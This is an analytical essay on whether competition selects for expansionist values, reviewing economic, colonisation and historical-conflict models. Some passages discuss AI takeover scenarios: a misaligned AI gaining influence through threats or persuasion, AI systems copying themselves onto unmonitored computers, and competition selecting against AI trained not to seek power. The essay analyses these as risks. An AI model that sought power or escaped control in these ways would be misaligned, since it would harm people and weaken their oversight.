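A more ordinary example has the same structure. Two agents start with equal wealth and earn 10% on it each round. The expander reinvests all its income. The spender devotes 2% of its income to its final goal and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 9.8% a round. After 100 rounds, the expander has about 13,800 times its original wealth and the spender has about 11,500 times, so the spender still holds 45% of their combined wealth.

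The spender could have provided more for its goal by waiting. A patient agent with the same goal would reinvest everything for 100 rounds, tie with the expander, and then devote all 13,800 units to its goal. If the spender also gave everything away at the end, its goal would have received about 11,700 units, including what it gave along the way. Waiting provides about 18% more. Nobody watching the first 100 rounds could tell the patient agent from the expander.

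Without a final round, the spender's share keeps falling, to 14% after 1,000 rounds and 1% after about 2,500. But by then the expander would have grown by a factor of about 10<sup>104</sup>, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If agents compete only by growing into unclaimed resources, those resources will run out long before a 2% handicap becomes decisive.

But a race can continue without growth if rivals keep competing for the same stock. Suppose a tenth of all servers wear out each round, and agents win the replacements in proportion to what they invest. The spender would fall from half of the servers to 1% in about 2,300 rounds, and a shortage of atoms would not stop the decline. The patient agent would keep its half while it waited, but it would never be safe to start spending, so it would never put anything toward its goal.

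Waiting also requires patience and a secure future. With 10% growth per round, waiting is worthwhile only if the agent values a unit next round at more than 91% of a unit now. An agent that has more than a one in eleven chance of losing its goal each time its developer retrains it should spend immediately. Agents with the same final goal will therefore behave differently if they differ in patience or security, and selection will favour those that wait. Economists have studied this result in investors.

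### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general version of the argument in 2019. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with other aims controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99%. The argument rests on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources have a similar strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

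Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true, and listed about ten ways it could fail. The most important is the alignment problem. If people can't build AI systems that are both highly capable and on their side, the rival AI has a kind of thinking that they can't copy. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them and have less to fear from the same threat in return. An AI might also persuade people to want different things. And many people, like the impatient agent above, care more about the next few years than about the distant future.

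An obedient AI system makes this last problem worse. If it respects its user's short-term wishes, and the user prefers a comfortable life to a larger share of the world's computing power in 2060, the system won't copy a rival that reinvests everything. Letting it compete more freely would reduce the user's control over it.

When strategy-stealing works, it protects people's share by having all 99 groups acquire resources as aggressively as the AI they fear. The whole population would then be expansionist, judged by how it acquires resources, although nobody's final values had changed.

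### Colonisers who can't afford to stop

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), modelled interstellar colonisation in which colonists never coordinate to end the expansion. Colonies grow at "oases", such as stars, and then launch seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonists' values vary or can change, and each colony acts on its own.

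Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey. The number of colonies then multiplies by N/A each generation. If N/A were greater than 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could give up a little of that growth to travel faster or leave sooner, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until N/A equals 1 at the leading edge. A colony there then puts everything it has into launching seeds, and on average only one survives to found another colony.

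The colonists in Hanson's model plan ahead. They choose when to leave, how fast to fly and how tough to make their seeds based on what they expect other colonies to do. They are still subject to selection because the model lets their values vary, and the colonists at the front descend from those who valued whatever kept them there. Colonists who fall behind keep the same preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists ignore resources that take too long to exploit, so even extreme expansionists may leave a great deal untouched.

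When Shulman published the argument about Eudaimonians, Hanson accepted that patient colonisers could keep a large share if they competed as hard as everyone else at first and used only the oases that had fallen far behind the front, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether colonisers can preserve an instruction to stop and spend throughout the journey.

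Shulman expected the instruction to survive copying, since digital probes can compare redundant copies and correct errors far better than organisms can. The number of generations matters too. If each copying has a one in a thousand chance of losing the instruction, 99% of the surviving lineages still have it after 10 generations, but only 37% do after 1,000. Selection doesn't remove the faulty copies, because the assumption that was supposed to keep values safe, that they don't affect competition, also means that losing the instruction is no disadvantage during the race. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's short hops produce many generations and so give evolutionary pressure much more influence than long-range settlement, which needs only a few.

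Today's AI lineages look worse than Shulman's probes in this respect, because retraining can change a model's values without its developers meaning it to.

Selection might also work against expansionists. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. For this to hold, almost every aggressive civilisation would have to destroy itself before it spread, because a single survivor could fill the space the others left. The argument is more persuasive for rivals sharing one planet, where a war could ruin all of them.

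### Values that can't wait

Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, defines the grabby values selection thesis as the idea that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the most powerful civilisations or AI systems will tend to have those expansionist values. Buhler considers this trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. Selection could act within a civilisation or between civilisations. If a civilisation fixes its values early, only selection between civilisations remains, which Buhler expects to be much weaker. Buhler also takes seriously Shulman's argument that agents with little interest in expansion itself may still expand first to avoid falling behind.

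The Eudaimonians can postpone pursuing their values because they want something they can produce after the race, but an agent that objects to the race itself, or to one of the methods for winning it, can't postpone acting on its objection. Buhler's main example is concern about suffering. An agent that cares about suffering has to consider how much of it expansion would cause, which an indifferent rival can ignore. Buhler concludes that the civilisations that expand most will probably care relatively little about suffering.

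Refusing to use a method can slow an agent's growth far more than a 2% budget does. Suppose a fifth of the expander's income comes from a method that another agent refuses to use, so that the second agent grows by 8% a round instead of 10%. Its share falls from half the total to 14% after 100 rounds, while the 2% spender took about 1,000 rounds to fall that far. The agent can't avoid this loss by setting its objection aside until the race is over, because it would then be using the method it objects to.

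The size of the penalty depends on the agent's other options. One of Buhler's readers compared the routes to advanced technology with paths up a mountain. If there are many, an agent that refuses one can take another and lose little, but if there is only one, an agent that refuses it loses the contest. Customers or regulators may also reward an agent for refusing.

An aversion to power-seeking belongs with these values. Because it restricts what an agent does now, competition is more likely to select against it than against any goal the agent could serve later. This complicates AI safety, because planning might protect a harmless final goal that a developer gives a system, but unregulated rivals can exploit a system that has been trained not to acquire power.

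### What a coordinating authority could change

Planning ahead best protects agents' values from selection when the race to expand eventually ends and the agents are patient and pass on their goals reliably. Many different values can then survive, although all the agents expand while the race lasts. Planning protects neither values nor restraint when agents must keep using all their resources to defend what they hold, or when retraining gradually replaces their goals. Each agent may understand the problem, but one that slows down alone falls behind the others.

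In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that competition might eliminate the activities that people value for their own sake, leaving a productive economy with nobody in it to enjoy anything. Bostrom argued that only global coordination could reliably prevent this, and proposed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government and wouldn't have to run everything, but it would need enough control to prevent its members from undermining it and to change which ways of life succeed.

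The intervention could be small. In the example with two agents, a 2% tax on the expander's income would make both grow at 9.8%, and the spender could support its goal indefinitely without losing share. Offsetting a refusal that costs a fifth of an agent's income would take a 20% tax, which rivals would have much more reason to evade. A single authority would also have no competitor left to replace it if its own values were bad.

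Hanson (2008) similarly argued in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether our descendants include more reckless exploiters or more careful conservers will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In a March 1998 email to the computer engineer Wei Dai, headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson had explained why such coordination would be hard in space. Property rights would slow the wave of colonisation, and the effort needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead of it would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

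AI companies compete under very different conditions from space colonists. An authority might have to chase colonists at nearly the speed of light, but it can find an expansionist AI system more easily because data centres stay in one place, draw power from a grid and have legal owners. Hanson's result also requires that nobody can enforce a claim to unused resources, whereas courts routinely enforce claims to land, electricity and chips. The comparison with space becomes closer if AI systems can copy themselves onto unmonitored computers, or if governments decline to enforce limits because they expect rival governments to benefit.

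## Models of conflict between societies

Human societies have fought over land for thousands of years, usually with no higher authority to enforce their claims, so models of these conflicts give some idea of what selection does when nothing restrains expansion. In *Anti-Malthus* (2013), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica asked which kinds of society would hold the most land over the very long run. Their model favours expansionary societies, but this result depends on land being taken by force. Models in which societies compete in other ways give different results.

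### Plots, customs and disruptions

The model has identical plots of land, each with the same number of people. In every period, people make choices such as how hard to work, how many children to have, and whether to pay for weapons. They care only about what happens on their own plot in that period. An arrangement on a plot is incentive compatible if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody there could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

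Once people have kept to an equilibrium for several periods, they stay with it until something disrupts them. After a disruption they try other behaviour at random and soon settle into an equilibrium again, perhaps a different one. Levine and Modica compare them to prisoners of war, who quickly develop new hierarchies and use cigarettes as money.

A plot can have many equilibria because communities punish people who break their customs. If everyone shuns a neighbour who refuses to pay for weapons, paying becomes the best choice. Levine and Modica prove that any behaviour can be incentive compatible if people can see what their neighbours do and the punishment is harsh enough. Incentives then rule out very little, and conflict decides which customs last.

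Plots with compatible customs form societies. Each plot contributes some state power, a single number that measures the ability to disrupt others and resist disruption. A society's strength is the total state power of its plots. A society is expansionary if it tries to spread, whether by war, missionary work or trade. A non-expansionary society can resist disruption but does not disrupt its neighbours. At most one plot suffers a disruption in any period, and a conflict function sets the odds of disruption according to the strength of the societies involved.

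The model also has a noise level, ε. The probability of a disruption is roughly ε<sup>r</sup>, where r is the "resistance" to it. If ε is 0.01, a disruption with a resistance of 1 has about a 1% chance of happening in a given period, and one with a resistance of 2 has about a 0.01% chance. When an expansionary society is at least as strong as its rival, the rival's resistance is zero, so its chance of losing land does not shrink towards zero as ε does. A non-expansionary neighbour, however strong, is no more dangerous than a random accident, which has a resistance of 1.

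### Why strong but peaceful societies disappear

Let f(x) be the state power per plot of society x when it holds all the land and its members have settled on the weakest equilibrium that it allows. The weakest one counts because members can drift from one permitted arrangement to another, and that is when the society is easiest to overthrow. The theorem says that the society seen most in the long run is the one that solves

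maximise f(x), over all societies x that are both incentive compatible and expansionary.

If there are enough plots, the share of time that such a society holds all the land approaches 100% as ε approaches zero.

Even the winner is overthrown occasionally, after roughly (1/ε)<sup>R</sup> periods, where R is the total resistance along the easiest route to overthrowing it. With ε at 0.01, a society with R = 3 lasts about a million periods and one with R = 4 about a hundred million, so the second rules about 100 times as much of the time. With ε at 0.1, it rules only about ten times as much. The theorem therefore gives a clear winner only when disruptions are rare, and then a weaker society that happens to be in charge may stay there for an extremely long time.

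Some societies are stronger than the eventual winner but don't last, because their members are not doing what is best for themselves. An army of fanatics, for example, may be the most powerful force in the model. Levine and Modica call such groups barbarian hordes and mention Alexander the Great and Tamerlane. Hordes bring down established societies, and then more durable societies take over the land.

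Strong societies that don't try to expand gradually lose their territory. Suppose a society holds all of 100 plots and has a 1% chance in each period of losing one to a revolt or some other accident. The rebels have almost no power, but they can stay because the society doesn't try to disrupt them. If it never regains a plot, it will have lost everything after about 10,000 periods, however strong it was. In the model, lost plots sometimes return by chance, which slows the decline. An expansionary society would attack the rebels immediately. If they needed five plots before they could hold out against it, they would have to gain a plot in five successive periods, with a 1% chance each time. The probability of that is one in ten billion.

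In this argument, a society benefits from taking back what it has lost. Levine and Modica stress that resistance to disruption matters more in the long run than the power to conquer. But their model has no separate category for a society that recovers its own land without taking anyone else's. Such a society would probably be just as hard to wear down, although it would spread more slowly from a small start. The theorem therefore shows that passive societies don't last under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out the survival of restrained ones. An AI company that wins back lost customers and sues people who steal its models isn't passive, but it need not be expansionist.

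### Free resources and population size

Levine and Modica argue that a society's strength comes from its free resources, meaning the output left over after subsistence, the incentives that keep people working, and other claims such as transfers and elite consumption. The paper's title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until people can barely survive. A society at that limit has no free resources to use in a conflict.

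A simple production rule shows which population size conflict favours. Suppose z people on a plot produce 20√z units of output, and each person needs one unit to survive. This leaves 20√z − z units of free resources.

| People on the plot | Total output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4.0 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 1.0 | 0 |

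In Levine and Modica's example, conflict favours a population of 100, although the land could support 400 and people would be twice as rich if there were only 25 of them. Families want as many children as possible, so the limit of 100 goes against their wishes. It lasts because the society punishes families that have too many children and because societies with other limits are weaker.

A society whose customs are worse for fighting can still take land from one with better customs if it has more resources in total. For example, a society with 60 plots and 75 units of free resources on each has 4,500 units, while one with 40 plots and 100 units on each has 4,000. The society with the better customs wins in the long run only because it is harder to dislodge once it holds most of the land.

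Better technology makes the winning societies stronger but does not necessarily make their members richer. If output doubles at every population size in the example above, the favoured population rises from 100 to 400 and output per person stays at 2. If output instead grows with the logarithm of population, better technology can make people poorer before it makes them richer. With output equal to α ln(10 + z), where α is technology and z is population, output per person at the favoured size is about 6.0 when α is 20, 4.9 when α is 50, and 7.0 when α is 1,000.

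Free resources strengthen a society only if it spends them on conflict. Levine and Modica imagine people choosing between jewelry and swords. Everyone would rather have jewelry, but a society whose customs require swords will outlast one that lets people choose.

They also show that conflict can favour forced labour. Suppose effort costs a worker one unit and raises the chance of producing 1.5 units from 20% to 70%. The effort adds only 0.75 units on average, so it isn't worth making. But if the society punishes everyone who produces nothing, and the punishment is as bad as losing three units, people will work for no pay. Free resources then rise from 0.3 to 1.05 units per worker, but the workers are much worse off. Where punishment alone can't motivate people, as with inventive work that is hard to monitor, the society has to share the proceeds. It may then prefer to go without the work,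 even when it is worth more than it costs.

### Hegemony and outsiders

In a companion paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), Levine and Modica add to their model officials who want to enrich themselves and outsiders who can interfere without much risk of being invaded. Officials build up state power mainly to collect taxes, but that power is also useful in war. Societies differ in how far their courts and other institutions restrict tax collection.

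The paper's formulas give the following results if the state provides no public goods and taxes are fairly easy to collect (a tax effectiveness of 4 and a cost parameter of 0.2). Welfare here means the combined welfare of officials and producers.

| Limits on officials | State power | Tax rate | Producers' effort | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.100 | 20% | 75% | 0.28 |
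| None | 0.075 | 30% | 63% | 0.27 |

Conflict favours the society with moderate limits on its officials, although its welfare is about 31% lower than under strict limits. The most extractive society, which has no such limits, is weaker because its officials can tax people heavily without building up as much power. The favoured society therefore takes more from its producers than is good for overall welfare, but less than it could.

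This selection works only if outsiders are weak. Levine and Modica define a hegemony as a single society's control of all the land in a region. A hegemony is secure if the ratio (A + S)/A exceeds some threshold, where S is its state power and A is the strength of the outsiders. For example, if S is 100 and the threshold is 3, the hegemony is secure as long as A is below 50. If outsiders are too strong for even the strongest possible hegemony to be secure, weaker and more efficient societies hold land much more of the time.

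A version that Levine and Modica released later in 2013 adds that power may not grow in proportion to land. If power is proportional to land, a society with 100 units of land is 100 times as powerful as a society with one. If power grows with the square root of land, it is only ten times as powerful, and a hegemony is much harder to sustain. Levine and Modica suggest that nomadic foragers never formed hegemonies partly because, without stored food, a large army gathered in one place would starve. It isn't clear how well a million copies of an AI agent could combine their efforts, but in this model their hegemony would be harder to sustain if they did so poorly.

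As evidence, Levine and Modica estimate that a single state controlled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, whereas India and post-Roman continental Europe rarely had a hegemony. They attribute the difference to stronger outsiders, such as the Vikings and the English in Europe and the peoples of Central Asia in India. However, they judge outsiders' strength largely by population, and Mongolia's population was less than half a percent of China's. The Mongols still conquered China and founded the Yuan dynasty, which Levine and Modica count as a hegemony.

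### When people can choose where to live

In *Local Conventions* (2002), the economist Jeffrey Ely modelled people who choose their neighbourhood as well as their behaviour. Suppose working alone always returns 3, while trying to cooperate returns 4 with a neighbour who also cooperates and nothing with one who doesn't. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the neighbours do it. If nobody can move, cooperation can end when about a quarter of the people work alone by mistake, but it can start only when about three-quarters cooperate by mistake. Working alone therefore prevails in the long run, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

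Moving changes this, because a few people who start cooperating in an empty neighbourhood earn 4 each, which gives everyone else a reason to join them. Ely found that only efficient behaviour survives when people revise their location and behaviour together. Even when they very rarely get the chance to move, efficient behaviour remains common for a share of the time that doesn't shrink to zero. Oechssler (1993) had already reached a similar result for towns with different conventions.

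However, people need somewhere to go. If neighbourhoods can accept very few newcomers, working alone may prevail again. Leaving also has to be easy. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* describes groups in which a dominant individual takes a share of what subordinates produce. When migration is harder, subordinates have worse alternatives and inequality can evolve faster. Inequality is also higher when there are fewer groups or fewer connections between them.

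In these models, efficient behaviour benefits the people who choose it, but outsiders have no say in the choice. Outsiders also have no say when users choose among AI products.

### Spreading into empty land

Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011), in *The Spread of Inequality*, simulated societies that spread without fighting or attracting anyone. Ten populations started on a map with 100 sites. Half shared food equally, and the other half had five classes, with the upper classes taking their share first. Populations that ran into trouble sent up to 65 people to an empty site.

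The unequal societies spread to new sites faster, although they were smaller and, in a stable environment, more likely to die out. Their upper classes kept growing while food ran short, which caused repeated crises that drove people to leave. Once all the sites were full, a stable environment favoured the egalitarian societies because they went extinct less often. In a variable environment the unequal societies kept their advantage, because most of the deaths in bad years were among the poor and the upper classes survived.

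Rogers and colleagues compared the model with 15 archaeological case studies and found only two that contradicted it, but they describe this support as modest. The model also assumes that migrants always reproduce the class system they came from. Even so, it is a clear example of growth without an expansionist disposition. The unequal societies took most of the land, partly because it was empty, even though they were no more inclined to acquire it than egalitarian ones.

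### War and loyalty to the group

In Levine and Modica's main model, people contribute to war because their neighbours would punish them if they refused. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether people might evolve to fight even when fighting harms them individually. Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic (willing to make sacrifices for the group) or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight. Within a group, both traits are a disadvantage, because altruists make sacrifices for benefits that everyone shares and parochial people miss out on trade with other groups.

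Two groups interact peacefully only if both are tolerant enough, and hostility turns into war only if one side has an advantage. Suppose that one group is 60% tolerant and 30% parochial altruists, and the other is 50% tolerant and 10% parochial altruists. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, and the chance that hostility leads to war is 30% − 10%, or 20%, so war breaks out 14% of the time. If both groups had 30% parochial altruists, there would be no war. When there is a war and the stronger group wins, half of the other group's civilians die and the winners' children take their places.

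Neither trait spreads well alone, but the two can spread together. Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population is usually in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, nearly everyone is a parochial altruist. In the other, nearly everyone is tolerant and selfish, wars are rare, and trade is profitable. The population occasionally switches quite suddenly between them. In the warlike condition, about 3.6% of people die in war each generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles cite for early humans, so the result doesn't require an implausible amount of killing.

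In this model, selection can sustain either a hostile population or a peaceful one under the same rules, and which one holds at a given time depends on the population's history. Parochial altruism becomes less common when groups are larger or people move between them more often. If firms regularly copied AI agents from one another, this kind of group loyalty might weaken in a similar way.

### Seizure and voluntary choice

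In all four cases, what spreads depends largely on how one society gains on another. Selection favours whatever makes societies powerful and quick to retake lost ground when they seize land from each other, but it favours what is good for people when they choose freely. A society that wins under one rule may therefore lose under the other. Levine and Modica defend their emphasis on seizure by noting that the Carthaginians didn't emigrate to Rome, but they accept that voluntary movement also happens and pushes towards efficiency.

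Conquest and voluntary defection can operate at once. Suppose a conquering society seizes 3% of its neighbour's land and people each round, but loses 4% of its own to the neighbour through defection. Its share of the total will settle at about 43%. If it then closes its borders and the defections stop, it eventually takes everything. The freedom to leave is therefore a weak protection against conquest if the stronger society can take that freedom away. A company that makes it hard for customers to leave does something similar but far milder.

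Competition among AI systems could take either form. A firm that wins contracts because customers prefer its agents is closer to Ely's neighbourhoods, and a program that copies itself onto other people's computers is closer to Levine and Modica's armies. Buying up scarce chips falls somewhere in between, because the seller agrees to the deal but rivals who can no longer get chips have no part in it.

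### How much depends on the assumptions

Levine and Modica say their strongest assumption is that a single number can represent a society's strength. Under this assumption, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is also stronger than C. Real conflicts needn't work this way. If A's navy beats B, B's cavalry beats C, and C's fortresses hold out until A runs out of money, there is no strongest society for the theorem to identify. AI companies and agents differ in wealth, hacking ability, access to chips, and public trust, and an advantage in one can be useless against an advantage in another.

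This does more to weaken the claim that the strongest society wins than the claim that the winner will be expansionary. If A, B and C replace one another in an endless cycle, a fourth society that never retook lost land would probably still disappear.

Alliances are a more serious problem for expansion. In the model, divided opponents are never more dangerous than united ones, but nobody plans an alliance against the leading society, because people consider only their own plot and the current period. Real rivals can anticipate an expansionist's moves and unite against it. Levine and Modica also point out that the small Kingdom of Sardinia survived between Austria and France because each wanted a buffer against the other. The model can't represent buffers because its plots have no location, unlike Peter Turchin's simulation of war, which uses a real map.

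The assumption that no outside force intervenes matters even more. In a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), Levine and Modica model two societies, each run by either military or commercial elites. Military elites live on taxes, so conquering a neighbour doubles their income. Commercial elites pay the taxes, and conquest doesn't reduce what they pay, so they have much less reason to attack. If outsiders are weak, the most stable outcome is still a militarised society that controls everything. But if outsiders are strong, taxes in the commercial societies are low enough, and defence depends more on effort than on fortifications, the most stable outcome is two commercial societies side by side, which Levine and Modica call "survival of the weakest".

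They checked the model against 15 periods in the history of India, China and Europe, and it predicted the outcome correctly in 14. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had to judge for themselves whether outsiders and fortifications were strong or weak in each period, and the periods cover only three regions. The theoretical result is still important, because it shows that a change in outside pressure can reverse which societies conflict favours, even when the societies keep fighting each other.

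Outside intervention can also prolong a war. In a model from the same handbook chapter, outsiders step in whenever one side has lost a certain amount of land. If they step in very early, the front barely moves. If they wait somewhat longer, the side they rescue may be able to counterattack until its opponent needs rescuing in turn. The war then swings back and forth for decades, and neither side conquers the other or has to give up trying.

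Courts and regulators could be much more effective than the outsiders in Levine and Modica's models, since they can punish an expansionist directly, without waiting until it is winning. But to restrain AI companies this way, a government would need power that doesn't depend on them. The outsiders in the models are strong regardless of who wins the war. A government that relies on a company's AI systems for its defence is in a weaker position than England was when it intervened in the wars of continental Europe.

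## The historical record of war and expansion

Plots of land in Levine and Modica's model have no location, but for most of recorded history, large states formed mainly in Egypt, the Near East, Central Asia and China. If war selects among societies, such states should appear first where war was most intense. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested that prediction in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, using a simulation on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia.

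### A simulated map of empires

The simulation divides the map into squares 100 km on a side. Each of the 2,647 squares where farming is possible starts as an independent society. A society can have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help huge populations hold together, such as a professional bureaucracy or a willingness to trust people from other ethnic groups. Maintaining these traits burdens smaller communities, so a square loses one far more easily than it gains one. If the yearly chance of gaining a trait were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of losing it 1 in 500, only about 5% of squares would have it at any time.

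War can make ultrasocial traits common. Every square on a border gets one chance a year to attack a neighbour. An attacker's power is 1 + βUS, where S is the number of squares in its society, U is the average number of ultrasocial traits per square, and β is a constant. Defenders use the same formula but get a bonus for altitude. The chance of success is the difference between the two powers divided by their sum, so an attack on a society of equal power always fails. With β at 1, a society of ten squares with two traits each has a power of 21. Its attack on a society of five squares with one trait each, which has a power of 6, succeeds 56% of the time. If the defenders live at 2,000 metres and each kilometre adds 4 to their power, the chance falls to 20%.

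The winner annexes the square, and its traits may also replace those of the people there, through conversion, assimilation, expulsion or massacre. Military technology makes this replacement more likely. The technology spreads outwards from the squares beside the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads developed mounted warfare.

Turchin and colleagues compared the results with historical atlases, recording how often each square belonged to a state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres in each of three thousand-year periods. This gave 7,941 data points. They then switched off parts of the simulation to see which mattered. The table gives the share of the variation in the real map that each version explains.

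| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Altitude has no effect | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

The third row is the most informative about selection. In this simulation, military technology raises the chance that the losers' institutions disappear after a defeat, but it doesn't help anyone win a battle. Making that chance equal everywhere therefore makes the map of empires almost unpredictable.

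The 7,941 points are not all independent, since a single empire of a million square kilometres fills 100 squares. In a separate analysis that allowed for this kind of clustering, distance from the steppe, how long people had farmed, and altitude together explained 42% of the variation.

The simulation doesn't test whether war selects for a disposition to expand, because every border square attacks at the same rate whatever its traits. The simulated societies differ instead in their ability to hold a large territory together. If societies did inherit different rates of attack, the aggressive ones would probably spread, but largely because the rules don't penalize failed attacks.

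The computational social scientist Russell Thomas objected to the simulation on other grounds, arguing in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014) that its labels are arbitrary. He imagines a simulation of firms in which each has a string of ones and zeros called "intellectual capital", and firms with more ones tend to acquire the others. The string could stand for anything that helps a firm win, and an acquisition could also be a merger or a bankruptcy. Likewise, "war" in the original simulation could stand for migration, colonisation or any other process by which territories grow.

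Turchin's team replied that simplicity is a virtue in a theory, and that ultrasocial traits are more specific than Thomas allowed because they benefit the whole society at a cost to its parts. The simulation does include that cost. But the team also wrote that the simulation's accuracy "speaks for itself". Thomas has the better argument on this point, because many different mechanisms can produce the same map. He proposed a rival explanation in which complex society spreads from Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and northern China without war. The 2013 paper compared the full simulation only with reduced versions of itself.

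Thomas also thought altitude was a poor measure of how defensible land is, since a high plateau can be flat. He suspected including altitude improved the fit by keeping empires off the plateaus of Central Asia. The team answered that altitude was not a strong predictor, but in its results the fit drops from 65% to 48% without it. Another objection was that chariots first spread around the eastern Mediterranean as prestige goods for elites and became important in war only later. The team said it had no space to answer this objection.

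### Seventeen explanations compared

The next large test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), followed societies through time. It used Seshat, a databank in which researchers code historical and archaeological evidence as numbers. The data covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The three outcomes were scale (population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in hierarchies, and the specialisation of government, which combines 11 features such as full-time judges and examinations for officials.

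The team took 17 predictors from rival theories about why states grow, including measures of farming, war, irrigation, markets, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in punishing gods. They predicted each outcome a century ahead from its present value and some combination of the predictors. Searching more than 100,000 combinations will turn up some good fits by luck, so the team penalised models with more terms and checked predictions on data left out of the fitting.

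The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on scale, hierarchy and government. The variety of weapons and armour also predicted hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale was too weak to distinguish from chance. How productive farming was and how long people had practised it mattered as well. Models that combined farming with useful functions of the state, such as public works or markets, fitted much worse.

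The models explained around 90% of the variation, partly because a society's size in one century is a very good predictor of its size in the next. Without the terms for a society's own past, they still explained between 58% and 71%.

Farming alone wasn't enough to produce large states. Of 88 world regions where agriculture was common by 500 BCE, 23% had produced no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE. Where such states did form, they most often appeared about two thousand years after farming began.

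The fitted equation for scale allows a closer look at how expansion proceeds:

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

One unit of scale is roughly a tenfold difference in population, so a scale of 6 means about a million people. For a region with a yield of one tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, the equation settles at a scale of about 4.6, or 36,000 people, without iron and cavalry (a score of 0), and at 6.0 with both (a score of 2). The predicted scale rises two-thirds of the way from 4.6 to 6.0 in four centuries, then grows more slowly.

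Turchin and colleagues report that the largest empires fluctuated around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years after the cavalry revolution, until gunpowder raised the limit again. This fits the view that technology limits how large empires can get, and that the maximum changes little between advances. If war had steadily been making rulers more expansionist over those two millennia, the size of the largest empires didn't reflect it.

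Transport also limited how much territory a state could control. The Aztecs had effective weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they moved armies and supplies on foot and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. In Hawaii, several chiefdoms had fought for generations without a lasting winner, but King Kamehameha I united the whole archipelago soon after Western arms arrived. The guns can explain his success even if he wanted land no more than earlier chiefs did.

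The study measures size and complexity, which are poor stand-ins for a disposition to expand. A state can grow because neighbours join it for protection, or because its farmers have more children. Armour and fortifications suggest that people felt threatened, whether or not they ever attacked anyone. The team tested the archaeologist Charles Spencer's idea that large territory led to more complex government, and found no support for it. They did not test whether the societies keenest to expand were the ones that became large.

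*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) coded 73 societies from ethnographic and historical sources. Larger and more hierarchical societies could kill more people in total, but they were not reliably more indiscriminate in killing wartime enemies.

### What archaeologists and historians dispute

Turchin told the magazine *Science* that most archaeologists reject the warfare theory, and attributed this to a dislike of the idea that war could have good effects. A more specific objection comes from the anthropologist William Taylor, who accepts that horses changed societies but notes that nobody is sure when people began riding them, according to Big Think. Random mistakes in the dates would probably make the effect of cavalry look weaker than it was. Mistakes would be more serious if scholars had inferred early riding partly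 from the presence of large states.

Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, who studies human behavioural ecology, questioned whether cavalry could be the cause when very large empires didn't appear until 300 to 400 years later. The fitted equation produces a delay of about that length, because each century's growth starts from the size already reached. But the team fitted the equation to the same history, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

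Cause could also run the other way, with large states inventing better weapons. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) addressed this and found that a society's population, territory and government did not predict its military technology. Cavalry is the clearest case, because stateless people on the steppe invented it and farming empires had to acquire it from outside. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that large societies were more common near the steppe and where farming was old, but not where land was naturally more fertile. However, distance from the steppe is only a proxy for war and might also capture distance from trade routes.

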